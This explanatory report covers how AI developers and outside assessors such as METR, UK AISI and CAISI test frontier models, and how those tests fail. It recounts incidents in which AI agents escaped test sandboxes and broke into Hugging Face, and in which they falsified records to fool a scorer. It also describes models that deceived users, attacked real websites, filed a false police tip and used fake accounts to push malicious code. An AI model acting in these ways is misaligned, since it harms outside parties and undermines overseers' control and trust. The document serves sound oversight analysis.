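Readers can use some of these disclosures to correct the results numerically. A reader who knows a grader's misses and false alarms can apply the formula above, and one who disagrees with a scoring rule can see its effect by comparing METR's three estimates. Readers can't correct for evaluation awareness this way, because nobody can count the cases where a model recognizes a test but doesn't say so.

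ISED also wants assessors to state their relationship with the developer and report confidence intervals. It accepts that assessors cannot publish everything, because detailed attack results would help attackers and published questions soon leak into training data. It proposes that assessors describe the test to the public in general terms and send the sensitive details to the developer or a trusted government body. The public can then see that an assessor checked the grader, but may not be able to judge how well.

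## What company testing caught and missed

Companies sometimes publish accounts of their own tests and failures, with details that a score leaves out, such as who noticed a fault and what they did about it. These accounts can show that something happened, but not how often. Companies also choose most of the cases they publish, and they cannot report failures that nobody noticed.

### Microsoft's red team

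Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) report that by October 2024 the team had carried out more than 80 operations on over 100 products. Some products were models, and others were complete applications such as Microsoft's copilots.

For each operation, the team considers what the system can do and where people will use it, and decides which outcomes would be serious. It then works backwards to how an attacker, or an ordinary user by accident, could cause them. Microsoft's open-source tool, PyRIT, generates variations on attacks and scores the answers. For subjects such as medicine, where automated scoring is less reliable, the team asks specialists.

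The paper draws eight lessons from this work, and five of them come with a case study.

| Lesson | System in the case study | What the team did or found |
|---|---|---|
| Simple attacks often work as well as sophisticated ones | Model that reads text and images | Its safeguards were much weaker for images than for text |
| Red-teaming differs from benchmarking | Advanced language model | The team combined it with speech software to demonstrate an automated scammer |
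| Human judgement is crucial | Chatbot | Testers played users in distress, and experts are helping to write guidelines for judging the replies |
| Social harms are common but hard to measure | Image generator | Testers asked for pictures of people such as bosses and secretaries, 50 times per request, and labelled the genders by hand |
| Language models add to existing security risks | Video-processing application | An outdated component could have given an attacker access to internal systems |

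The video case is the most informative because it includes the fault, its cause and the repair, which was to update the component and isolate it from the network. The flaw was a well-known type and had nothing to do with the language model, so testing the model alone would have missed it. For the scam, distress and image cases, the paper describes what the team looked for but gives no failure rates.

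The other three lessons, which rest more on general experience, are to understand what a system can do and where people use it, to use automation to cover more risks, and to expect that the work of securing AI will never be complete. For the last, Bullwinkel and colleagues cite several rounds of attack and repair on Microsoft's Phi-3 models. They were also pleasantly surprised by the later Phi-3.5 models, whose refusals and resistance to jailbreaks carried over well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch even though Microsoft had done the later stages of training only in English. They do not know whether this holds for languages with less training text.

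The paper does not report how many of the 80 operations found a serious fault, or how many faults Microsoft repaired. The red team only identifies risks, and the product teams are responsible for reducing them. This keeps testers from judging their own repairs, but the paper does not show whether the products became safer.

Microsoft has since looked for more testers outside the company. *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming* (Siva Kumar, 2026) introduced Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance, a partnership with universities, researchers and regional experts. Siva Kumar and co-authors had asked in the 2025 paper how to adapt red-teaming to other languages and cultures.

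### Who can stop a release

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The new version flattered users, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that automated tests of the GPT-4o update had looked good and that the few users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly reported flattery. OpenAI had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o before, but had no release test for it. The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back the update on the testers' impressions alone, and chose to release it.

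Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the testers. The user trials were a particularly poor guide, since people often like flattery and may have approved of the model because it flattered them.

In September 2026 OpenAI made the opposite decision and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*, 2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained to the Wall Street Journal that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done (Zeff, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). She said it also went ahead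 with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when this might be unsafe.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against release | Some expert testers' impressions | Poor results on alignment tests, worse than the predecessor's |
| Evidence for release | Good automated tests and approval from trial users | Better at long tasks and at writing |
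| Release test for the fault | None | Yes |
| Decision | Released, then withdrawn | Shelved |

The findings about GPT-6.1 Astra carried more authority partly because they came from tests designed to find those faults. OpenAI could compare test results with an earlier model's, but it could not do that with a feeling that something was off. The company had also changed its rules for blocking models. After the GPT-4o episode, it said that problems such as deception, unreliability and personality could be reasons to block an update, Franzen reported for VentureBeat. With GPT-6 Astra, it added an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use.

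Two cases are too few to show that these rules made the difference. OpenAI might have shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under the old rules too, since an agent that acts without permission can do more damage than a chatbot that flatters, and OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems only two months earlier. OpenAI also made the final decision in both cases. Its internal Safety Advisory Group assesses models and safeguards but only makes recommendations to the company's leaders.

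Users' experience with GPT-4o confirmed that the testers had been right to worry. GPT-6.1 Astra's test results won't be confirmed this way because the model was not released. The episode does show that one version's results can be a poor guide to the next. Four weeks earlier, OpenAI had described the first Astra model as its most aligned yet and praised it for staying within the limits of its tasks.

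Anthropic internally criticizes its safety arguments as well as its models. In a pilot report, it argued that its summer 2025 models did not pose a significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe. It now publishes risk reports every three to six months. An internal stress-testing team reviews these reports, and outside reviewers have examined some of them. Such reviews can find errors that no attack on a model would expose, like treating the absence of observed sabotage as proof that a model is incapable of it. However, an internal team's objections matter only if someone has to answer them before the company relies on the report.

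### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which an agent must develop a working attack on software with a known flaw. OpenAI ran it without the safeguards of its public products so that it could measure the most its models could do. An internal research model that the company did not intend to release was mainly responsible for the break-in, although GPT-5.6 Sol also took part.

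The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but some found ways to reach the internet and to leave messages for one another in a shared software service. METR investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack.

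Most agents never took part in the board, but of the 533 active on it when the attack began, more than 90 per cent quickly joined the attack. They recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but thought it would help the others. OpenAI also found agents that read the board and left without taking part, and a few that tried to stop others from transferring private data.

METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible. They had found a way to produce the expected answers without doing the work, but expected the scorer to check their method too. They hoped to find clues in records of other test runs on Hugging Face. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method, so the attack gained them nothing. Some agents also tried to falsify records of their own actions to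 fool the scorer, and METR found small-scale falsification in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online, though it also describes their preoccupation with the scorer. The difference affects what a developer should fix, because keeping solutions off the internet would not have stopped agents that already had the answers and were worried about how the scorer would judge them.

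The impossible tasks were an important part of the problem. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that a model had solved. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible, but persistent agents that could not solve a task still had a reason to look for a way around the test.

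METR's account has limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 long transcripts, largely using AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI set the dates and could remove confidential details, although METR says that, except where noted, the removals left out nothing important to its conclusions. The investigation did not cover how the agents it examined had behaved earlier in training, their later attack on OpenAI's own systems or the company's response.

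### Warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report on the incident records several warnings before and after the attack began.

| Date (2026) | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not grasp the significance of the message board |
| 27 June | A security alert led staff to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
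| 4–5 July | The agents' activity caused an outage, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the service, made repairs and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a break-in | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | Another security alert pointed to unusual activity | OpenAI began stopping the test and linked its agents to the break-in the next day |

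OpenAI therefore had evidence of the message board about six weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, and its staff had traced one alert to the right test two weeks before it. The attack ended on 13 July, six days before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the test. Apollo Research has argued for embedding outside assessors in companies, and an assessor already at OpenAI might have recognised that the early signs mattered. But the June alert reached people who could have raised the alarm, and they let the run continue.

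As in the GPT-4o case, someone noticed a problem before the harm occurred, but the company had no rule requiring it to stop in response. The June responders had much stronger evidence than the GPT-4o testers, because they had found agents communicating in a way that nobody had authorised.

### What release tests could not have seen

Testing before release could not have prevented the break-in, because the main model was not a candidate for release and the harm occurred while OpenAI was measuring what its models could do. A company that checks alignment only before release leaves its internal models untested during the months when staff train and use them.

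Even if OpenAI had release-tested the same model, it might have found nothing. The attack depended on many agents sharing discoveries, which tests that run one agent at a time would not recreate. Some of the agents could also reason for far longer than OpenAI's public products allow, and longer runs were more likely to involve the message board.

The product's safeguards could also have hidden the problem. In preliminary experiments after the incident, OpenAI found that its production instructions and harness could reduce attempts to compromise outside systems more than a hundredfold. This benefits customers but makes the underlying tendency harder to detect. If a model misbehaved in half of its runs without these safeguards, a hundredfold reduction would leave one failure in 200 runs. A release test with 100 independent runs would then find no failures about 61 per cent of the time.

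Shared systems can also pass a problem from one model to the next. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found access credentials and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. A test of the second model in a clean environment would not have included those credentials or that code.

Testing during training had a better chance of catching the problem. OpenAI reviewed its training records after the incident and found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model. Some of the cheating had earned rewards, so training may have reinforced it.

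OpenAI also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. The system did not cover these tests at the time. The claim is plausible, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve the monitors, so they may be worse at detecting unfamiliar behaviour. Someone would also have had to act on the alert.

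### Claude's actions on real websites

Anthropic's models also caused incidents in 2026. In a group of cybersecurity evaluations built by one outside partner, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the open internet. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that one model published malicious software, another attacked outside systems, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs.

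The search of 481 million transcripts found four incidents, but these numbers do not give a reliable failure rate. Most of the transcripts presumably came from runs in which the model had no chance to do such harm, and the search software may have missed some incidents.

Unlike in the break-in at Hugging Face, the models here had been told that their targets were simulated. These cases are therefore weaker evidence that the models would attack a company they knew to be real.

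In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed further cases from evaluations and from its staff's everyday use of Claude. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts them into four kinds: Claude ran commands on a server by exploiting a basic software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, obtained data that should have required a fee or an access token, and got around limits on its tool for reading web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies.

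In one case, according to IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 made a false report to a local police department. It said that it might have information about a homicide and recalled seeing someone who matched the description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

Anthropic judged that the cases it found caused minimal harm and were much less serious than its earlier incidents. It notified the agencies and briefed the White House, but did not name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. That is a good reason to leave out the names, but without them the public has to rely largely on Anthropic's own judgement of the harm.

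Release tests were unlikely to reveal these problems unless testers had included similar websites. A tester could build an imitation police site and check whether Claude submits a false tip, but the web has many other forms that a model should not submit. Monitoring everyday use can find problems on sites that no tester chose, although by then Claude may already have submitted the form.

### What the companies changed

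After the break-in, OpenAI isolated its test environments more strictly and restricted their internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of all models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they use tools in training or evaluations. It also paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

OpenAI also changed its rule for serious alerts. In June, the run continued because nobody had decided that it should stop. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. People still have to carry out this rule, but OpenAI is working on systems that would stop a run automatically when nobody responds.

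OpenAI also based a new test on the incident. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a simulation in which OpenAI gave models the hardest ExploitGym tasks and tempting opportunities to attack the surrounding systems. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56 per cent of tests, while GPT-6 Astra never did. This suggests that OpenAI reduced this particular behaviour. However, even 100 tests without an attempted attack would be compatible with a true rate of 3 per cent, and Astra may have recognised the simulation.

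Anthropic added a program that watches for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* explains that the program blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic searched its recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its own sandbox software to reach forbidden outside systems. It did find configuration errors that models had used, though none led to harm outside the test environment.

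After the October cases, Anthropic went further and cut off live web access in its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. This protects the owners of real websites from Anthropic's tests. But customers will still use Claude on the live web, so Anthropic now needs imitation websites realistic enough to show how Claude will behave on real ones.

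## What outside assessors reported

A company that investigates itself decides what to examine and what to publish. Outside assessors can question both decisions, although they depend on the company for much of their evidence. By late 2026, they had completed enough assessments to compare their scope, their conclusions and the developers' responses.

### METR's pilot at four companies

From 16 February to 16 March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to find out whether AI agents working inside these companies could start a *rogue deployment*, a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. METR examined the companies themselves and the models their staff were already using, whereas most outside tests examine one model shortly before its release.

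METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw written reasoning, and answered a questionnaire about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was. METR then wrote a private report for each company, negotiated which non-public facts it could disclose, and wrote one public report. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments.

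In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. It judged the agents' means using six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks and information from the companies. The agents could finish software projects that would take experts days or weeks if progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an opponent.

METR's evidence on motive came from incidents that companies had published or told it about privately, and from cheating in its own tests. On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. As for opportunity, the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks, and the companies could monitor that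 reasoning. METR's *Updates* records that outside staff also spent three weeks stress-testing internal monitoring at Anthropic, and later tested OpenAI's, and found weaknesses.

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. Their motive is uncertain because cheating to finish a task does not show that an agent wants to run unsupervised. METR expected more robust deployments to become much more plausible within months. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face less than two months after METR published the report.

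METR was open about the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could withdraw silently until it approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore cannot know whether a fifth company took part and left, and a company with embarrassing results would have had the most reason to leave. Companies could also redact or anonymise their information, and METR noted this only when it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. To protect its relationships with the companies, METR left out some unflattering claims that it considered neither solid nor central, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. The pilot produced useful evidence about the industry, but a customer could not use it to choose between the four developers.

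### When the assessor runs out of hard tests

Tests before release increasingly depend on what the developer tells the assessor. When METR tested GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI answered a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. The answers increased METR's confidence in its measurements, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). METR also read the model's reasoning, which helped it judge that GPT-5 was probably not underperforming on purpose and revealed many cases of cheating.

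In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but had too few hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still judged, based partly on past trends and information from Anthropic, that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

For Mythos 5.1 in September, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answered a questionnaire and made a member of staff available for an interview. METR supplemented this evidence with its own tests, for which it had ten business days of access. If Anthropic had run a benchmark badly, METR would have had little chance of noticing from the score alone.

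### Testing an argument instead of a model

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports to assess whether the evidence supports each report's conclusion. For its first review, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR used drafts with and without redactions, written answers and interviews with staff. The table lists METR's verdicts on four later arguments.

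| Review, 2026 | Subject | Anthropic's rating of the risk | METR's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low | Agreed, but found several supporting claims weak |
| May | Automated research, February report | Very low | The report did not adequately support its conclusion |
| October | Misalignment, August report | Low | Agreed, but questioned the method |
| November | Automated research, August report | Low | Agreed, but thought a warning threshold might already have been crossed |

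In March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) accepted the report's conclusion but not all the reasons for it. Anthropic had also argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. In its May review, METR (2026) did not think the evidence was good enough to show this. Anthropic then planned changes to its report, and METR published an updated review alongside the original, with an appendix on the differences between the two. The updated review, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), still found the support inadequate.

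By August, Anthropic rated this risk as low, a weaker claim than the one METR had rejected. METR's criticism may have contributed to the change, but Anthropic also had more capable models by then. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), the company's best task-based tests had become so easy that they no longer distinguished between strong models.

#### The October review: misalignment

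The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes eight numbered claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The next three concern how likely misalignment is and how much harm to expect from it. Here Anthropic separates misalignment it knows about from misalignment it may have missed, and divides the latter into pervasive misalignment and misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. The fifth and sixth claims are that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe even if a model were misaligned. The last two are that Anthropic has considered enough kinds of threat, and that the risk of someone deliberately making a model misaligned is low.

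The third claim is that severe, pervasive misalignment is *very unlikely* to have gone unnoticed. Anthropic supports it with four weaker statements. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each make such misalignment "unlikely". Experiments with deliberately harmful training and a review of the models' actual training each make it "somewhat unlikely".

Four modest reasons can make a strong case together, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose each of two checks would miss a hidden fault one time in five. If the misses are independent, both checks will miss the fault one time in 25. But if the model recognises both checks as tests and behaves well in each, both could miss it one time in five. Anthropic acknowledges in its list of limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. An outsider can examine this kind of reasoning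 without running the model.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called the review relatively lightweight. METR questioned the method but affirmed that the risk was low, as Mowshowitz (2026) summarized in a heading in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing the company's comments, METR made minor changes but kept its conclusions.

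METR's agreement is limited evidence because METR worked only from the report. It could judge whether Anthropic's claims supported Anthropic's conclusion, but it could not check the logs behind those claims. In the same Risk Report, Anthropic disclosed that it had failed for eleven months to notice a gap in one of its classifiers for chemical and biological misuse. A reviewer relying on the company's documents during those months would probably have missed the gap too.

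#### The November review: automated research

METR had much more evidence for its next review because Anthropic shared a private version of the Risk Report and extensive internal data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought they might plausibly have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

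Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains the threshold in Anthropic's policy. To reach the threshold, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that AI automation caused the increase, rather than extra computing power or other inputs. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

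METR measured the acceleration in a companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR estimated that capabilities were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR concluded that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

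The best estimate is therefore right at the threshold, and the interval extends well to either side. Whether the threshold was met also depends on how much of the increase is attributed to AI. If progress doubled and AI accounted for 60 per cent of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace by a factor of 1.6, and someone could reasonably argue that this falls short. Cotra concluded from the published evidence that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold, while Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" it.

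Readers can't settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers speed up. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about how to combine it. More access gave METR better evidence than it had in October but made its conclusion harder for others to check.

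### Recommendations that received an answer

OpenAI's methodology review for gpt-oss left a clearer record of what the developer did, because OpenAI published which of the assessors' recommendations it adopted and why it declined the others. In October 2025, METR, one of the assessors, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up, so readers can compare the two accounts.

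According to OpenAI's safety report for gpt-oss, reviewers made 22 recommendations. The company acted on 11 of them, including nine of the 12 marked as highly urgent and two of the other ten. These counts do not show that the final estimate was right, since one of the three urgent recommendations OpenAI declined could matter more than all those it accepted. But a sceptical reader can examine the declined recommendations and judge the stated reasons.

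A revised risk report is harder to follow, because the developer can answer several criticisms in one rewritten paragraph and ignore another without saying so. Anthropic could attach a similar list to each Risk Report with little effort. But the gpt-oss assessors did not repeat the expensive experiments, so their agreement is weak evidence that OpenAI ran them correctly.

### Two developers test each other

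In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own alignment tests on the other's public models. They relaxed some external safeguards for the tests and published their findings in August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.

Anthropic found that o3, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, behaved at least as well as its own models in most tests. Anthropic was more concerned about GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which were more willing to help simulated users with harmful plans. OpenAI found that the Claude models followed a developer's instructions well when a user's request conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3.

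In OpenAI's tests of factual accuracy, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 per cent of the questions. They made fewer false statements than OpenAI's models, which answered more often. Whether this is better depends on what the tester measures. A model that refuses 70 of 100 questions and gets ten of the other 30 wrong gives a false answer to 10 per cent of all questions but to a third of those it attempts. A medical company might prefer that model to one that attempts all 100 and gets 20 wrong, although patients would often get no answer.

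Rival developers make capable assessors because they have the staff, computing power and experience to run difficult tests, and they bring tests that the other company's engineers have not spent months trying to pass. They also have commercial reasons to find faults in each other's products, and each knows that the other will publish next. Each company developed its tests on its own models, so fair rankings are difficult, and Anthropic cautioned against reading the results as an exact comparison.

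The exercise produced less evidence of repairs than the gpt-oss review. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, released after the tests, had improved in areas such as flattery, false statements and resistance to misuse. OpenAI was already developing GPT-5 when Anthropic ran its tests, so the timing does not show that Anthropic's findings caused the improvements.

### Government tests and the repairs that followed

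OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* says that tests by UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) led to "concrete improvements" in its systems. The company's earlier account of this work, published in September 2025, says CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses a computer on a person's behalf. Under certain conditions, the flaws could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the person on websites they had logged into.

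At first the flaws looked useless because of other protections. CAISI's testers then combined these flaws with an attack on the agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. As with the outdated component in Microsoft's video application, a test of the language model alone would have missed the problem. This is one of the best-documented outside findings, because OpenAI has described the fault, its consequences, the attack's success rate and the repair time.

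UK AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse and submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses. OpenAI responded by making engineering fixes, changing how it enforced its policies, and training its filters further. Anthropic worked with both institutes on its constitutional classifiers. After government testers found a universal jailbreak, Anthropic restructured the safeguards to address the underlying weakness instead of blocking only that attack. The companies themselves reported all of this.

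A later government test itself caused harm. UK AISI asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model had live internet access and ran without the usual cyber safeguards. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), it went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code.

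Nine of 43 runs is 21 per cent, and if the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could plausibly be about 11 to 35 per cent. A large test would not miss behaviour this common, but a test without internet access would have given the model no opportunity to contact a real developer. The institute published its findings in August 2026 and no longer enables internet access as standard in its cyber tests, so, like Anthropic, it now needs realistic imitations.

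UK AISI and Anthropic both investigated further and published their results in October. They agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. They disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised they were being tested. The original incident involved real people and organisations, which gave it some of the realism that could help answer this, but nobody could responsibly repeat it.

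### What outsiders found that insiders had missed

The ChatGPT Agent flaws are the clearest case of outsiders discovering a problem. OpenAI fixed them within a day of learning that they were exploitable, so its own staff are unlikely to have understood the danger and left the flaws in place.

Requests from outside assessors can also lead a developer's own staff to discover problems. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed only three of the four incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations, after using AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. That set contained the fourth incident, which occurred in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic widened its search to 481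 million transcripts only after staff found this incident. METR's request had led staff to list what they had, which exposed a gap that searching the same files again would not have found.

In much of its other work, METR made new judgements about facts the companies already knew. Companies had supplied some of the incidents in the pilot, and Anthropic's staff had most of the data on research speed before METR saw it. METR combined this evidence and published conclusions that the companies had not reached or had not wanted to state so plainly. This is valuable, particularly when a company has a commercial interest in a milder conclusion, but it shouldn't count as evidence that outsiders are better at finding faults.

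Published reports rarely let a reader distinguish what outside assessors discovered from what the internal team already knew. A sentence such as "external testing identified several weaknesses" could describe new faults or ones the internal team had already recorded. To show the difference, the developer would have to make a dated list of known faults before the outside assessors began, keep it from them, and publish how many of their findings were on it.

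Such a record would also give a rough estimate of how many faults both teams had missed. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate the size of an animal population from two rounds of trapping. If the first team finds $a$ faults, the second finds $b$, and $c$ of them are the same, the estimated total is

$$\hat{N} = \frac{ab}{c}.$$

Suppose the health company's staff find 20 faults in the medical assistant and an outside team finds ten, five of which are on the staff's list. The outsiders have found a quarter of the faults known to the staff. If they also found a quarter of all the faults, there are 40 in total. The two teams have found 25 between them, which leaves about 15 that nobody has found.

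The estimate assumes that the two teams find faults independently. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious faults, so the overlap will be too large and the estimated total too low. Outsiders who use different methods reduce this problem. But if the company keeps the list secret, they will spend part of their limited time rediscovering faults that it could have told them about.

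## Access, money and the right to publish

Outside assessors negotiate terms with the developer, and those terms affect how much anyone can learn from their reports. Calling an assessor "independent" reveals little about the terms, so it is more useful to ask who pays the assessor, who picks its staff, who sets the questions, what it can see, who can cut its report and who hears disputes. An assessor is often independent in some of these respects but not others. For example, one that takes no money from a developer may still need the developer's permission to publish.

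### From testing contracts to embedded assessors

In November 2025 OpenAI published illustrative excerpts from its contracts with organisations that test its models before release. Ten months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving embedded assessors "employee-like access". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised the same.

Anthropic announced its first partner, the consulting firm Accenture, in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). METR followed in October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace.

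In November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, the non-profit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of models. The table draws on Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the companies' announcements.

| Arrangement | Money and resources | Access | Publication |
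|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's contract excerpts, 2025 | OpenAI offers payment, free use of its models or both | Usually models ready for release, with more where a test requires it | OpenAI must approve each publication in writing |
| Accenture at Anthropic, September 2026 | Each side expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years | Comparable to an employee's | No standard yet for how to report findings |
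| METR at Anthropic, October 2026 | METR takes no money from AI companies but uses free tokens | "Employee-like" | Anthropic may redact non-public information, and METR may disclose that it did |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, November 2026 | OpenAI supplies tools and computing power | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some researchers | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
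| Transluce at OpenAI, November 2026 | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | A handful of models, selected alignment tests and past transcripts | OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information, and Transluce may publish nothing about internal-only models |

### Who pays

OpenAI says it offers compensation to all its outside assessors and that payment never depends on the result. This rules out a fee for a favourable report, but a milder conflict of interest remains, because an assessor who hopes for another contract has a reason not to upset the client.

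METR avoids that problem by relying mainly on donations. It says it has not accepted funding from AI companies and cannot accept donations from employees of the leading ones. However, it uses what it calls "significant free tokens" from developers for its evaluations, research and engineering. If a developer stopped supplying them, METR's work could become much more expensive. AVERI, an institute that develops AI auditing, also refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives. It took no compensation for an audit of Google DeepMind, according to *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

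Accenture's position is different. Each side expects to invest $1 billion in building capacity for independent evaluation, an average of $200 million a year. Accenture also helps businesses and governments use AI, so it presumably earns more when customers trust the models. A firm of its size depends less on any single client than a small testing company does, but has more business to lose by offending one. In October, Anthropic wrote that an assessor should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on it financially or operationally. To judge whether Accenture meets that standard, readers would need to know how much it earns from work connected with Anthropic.

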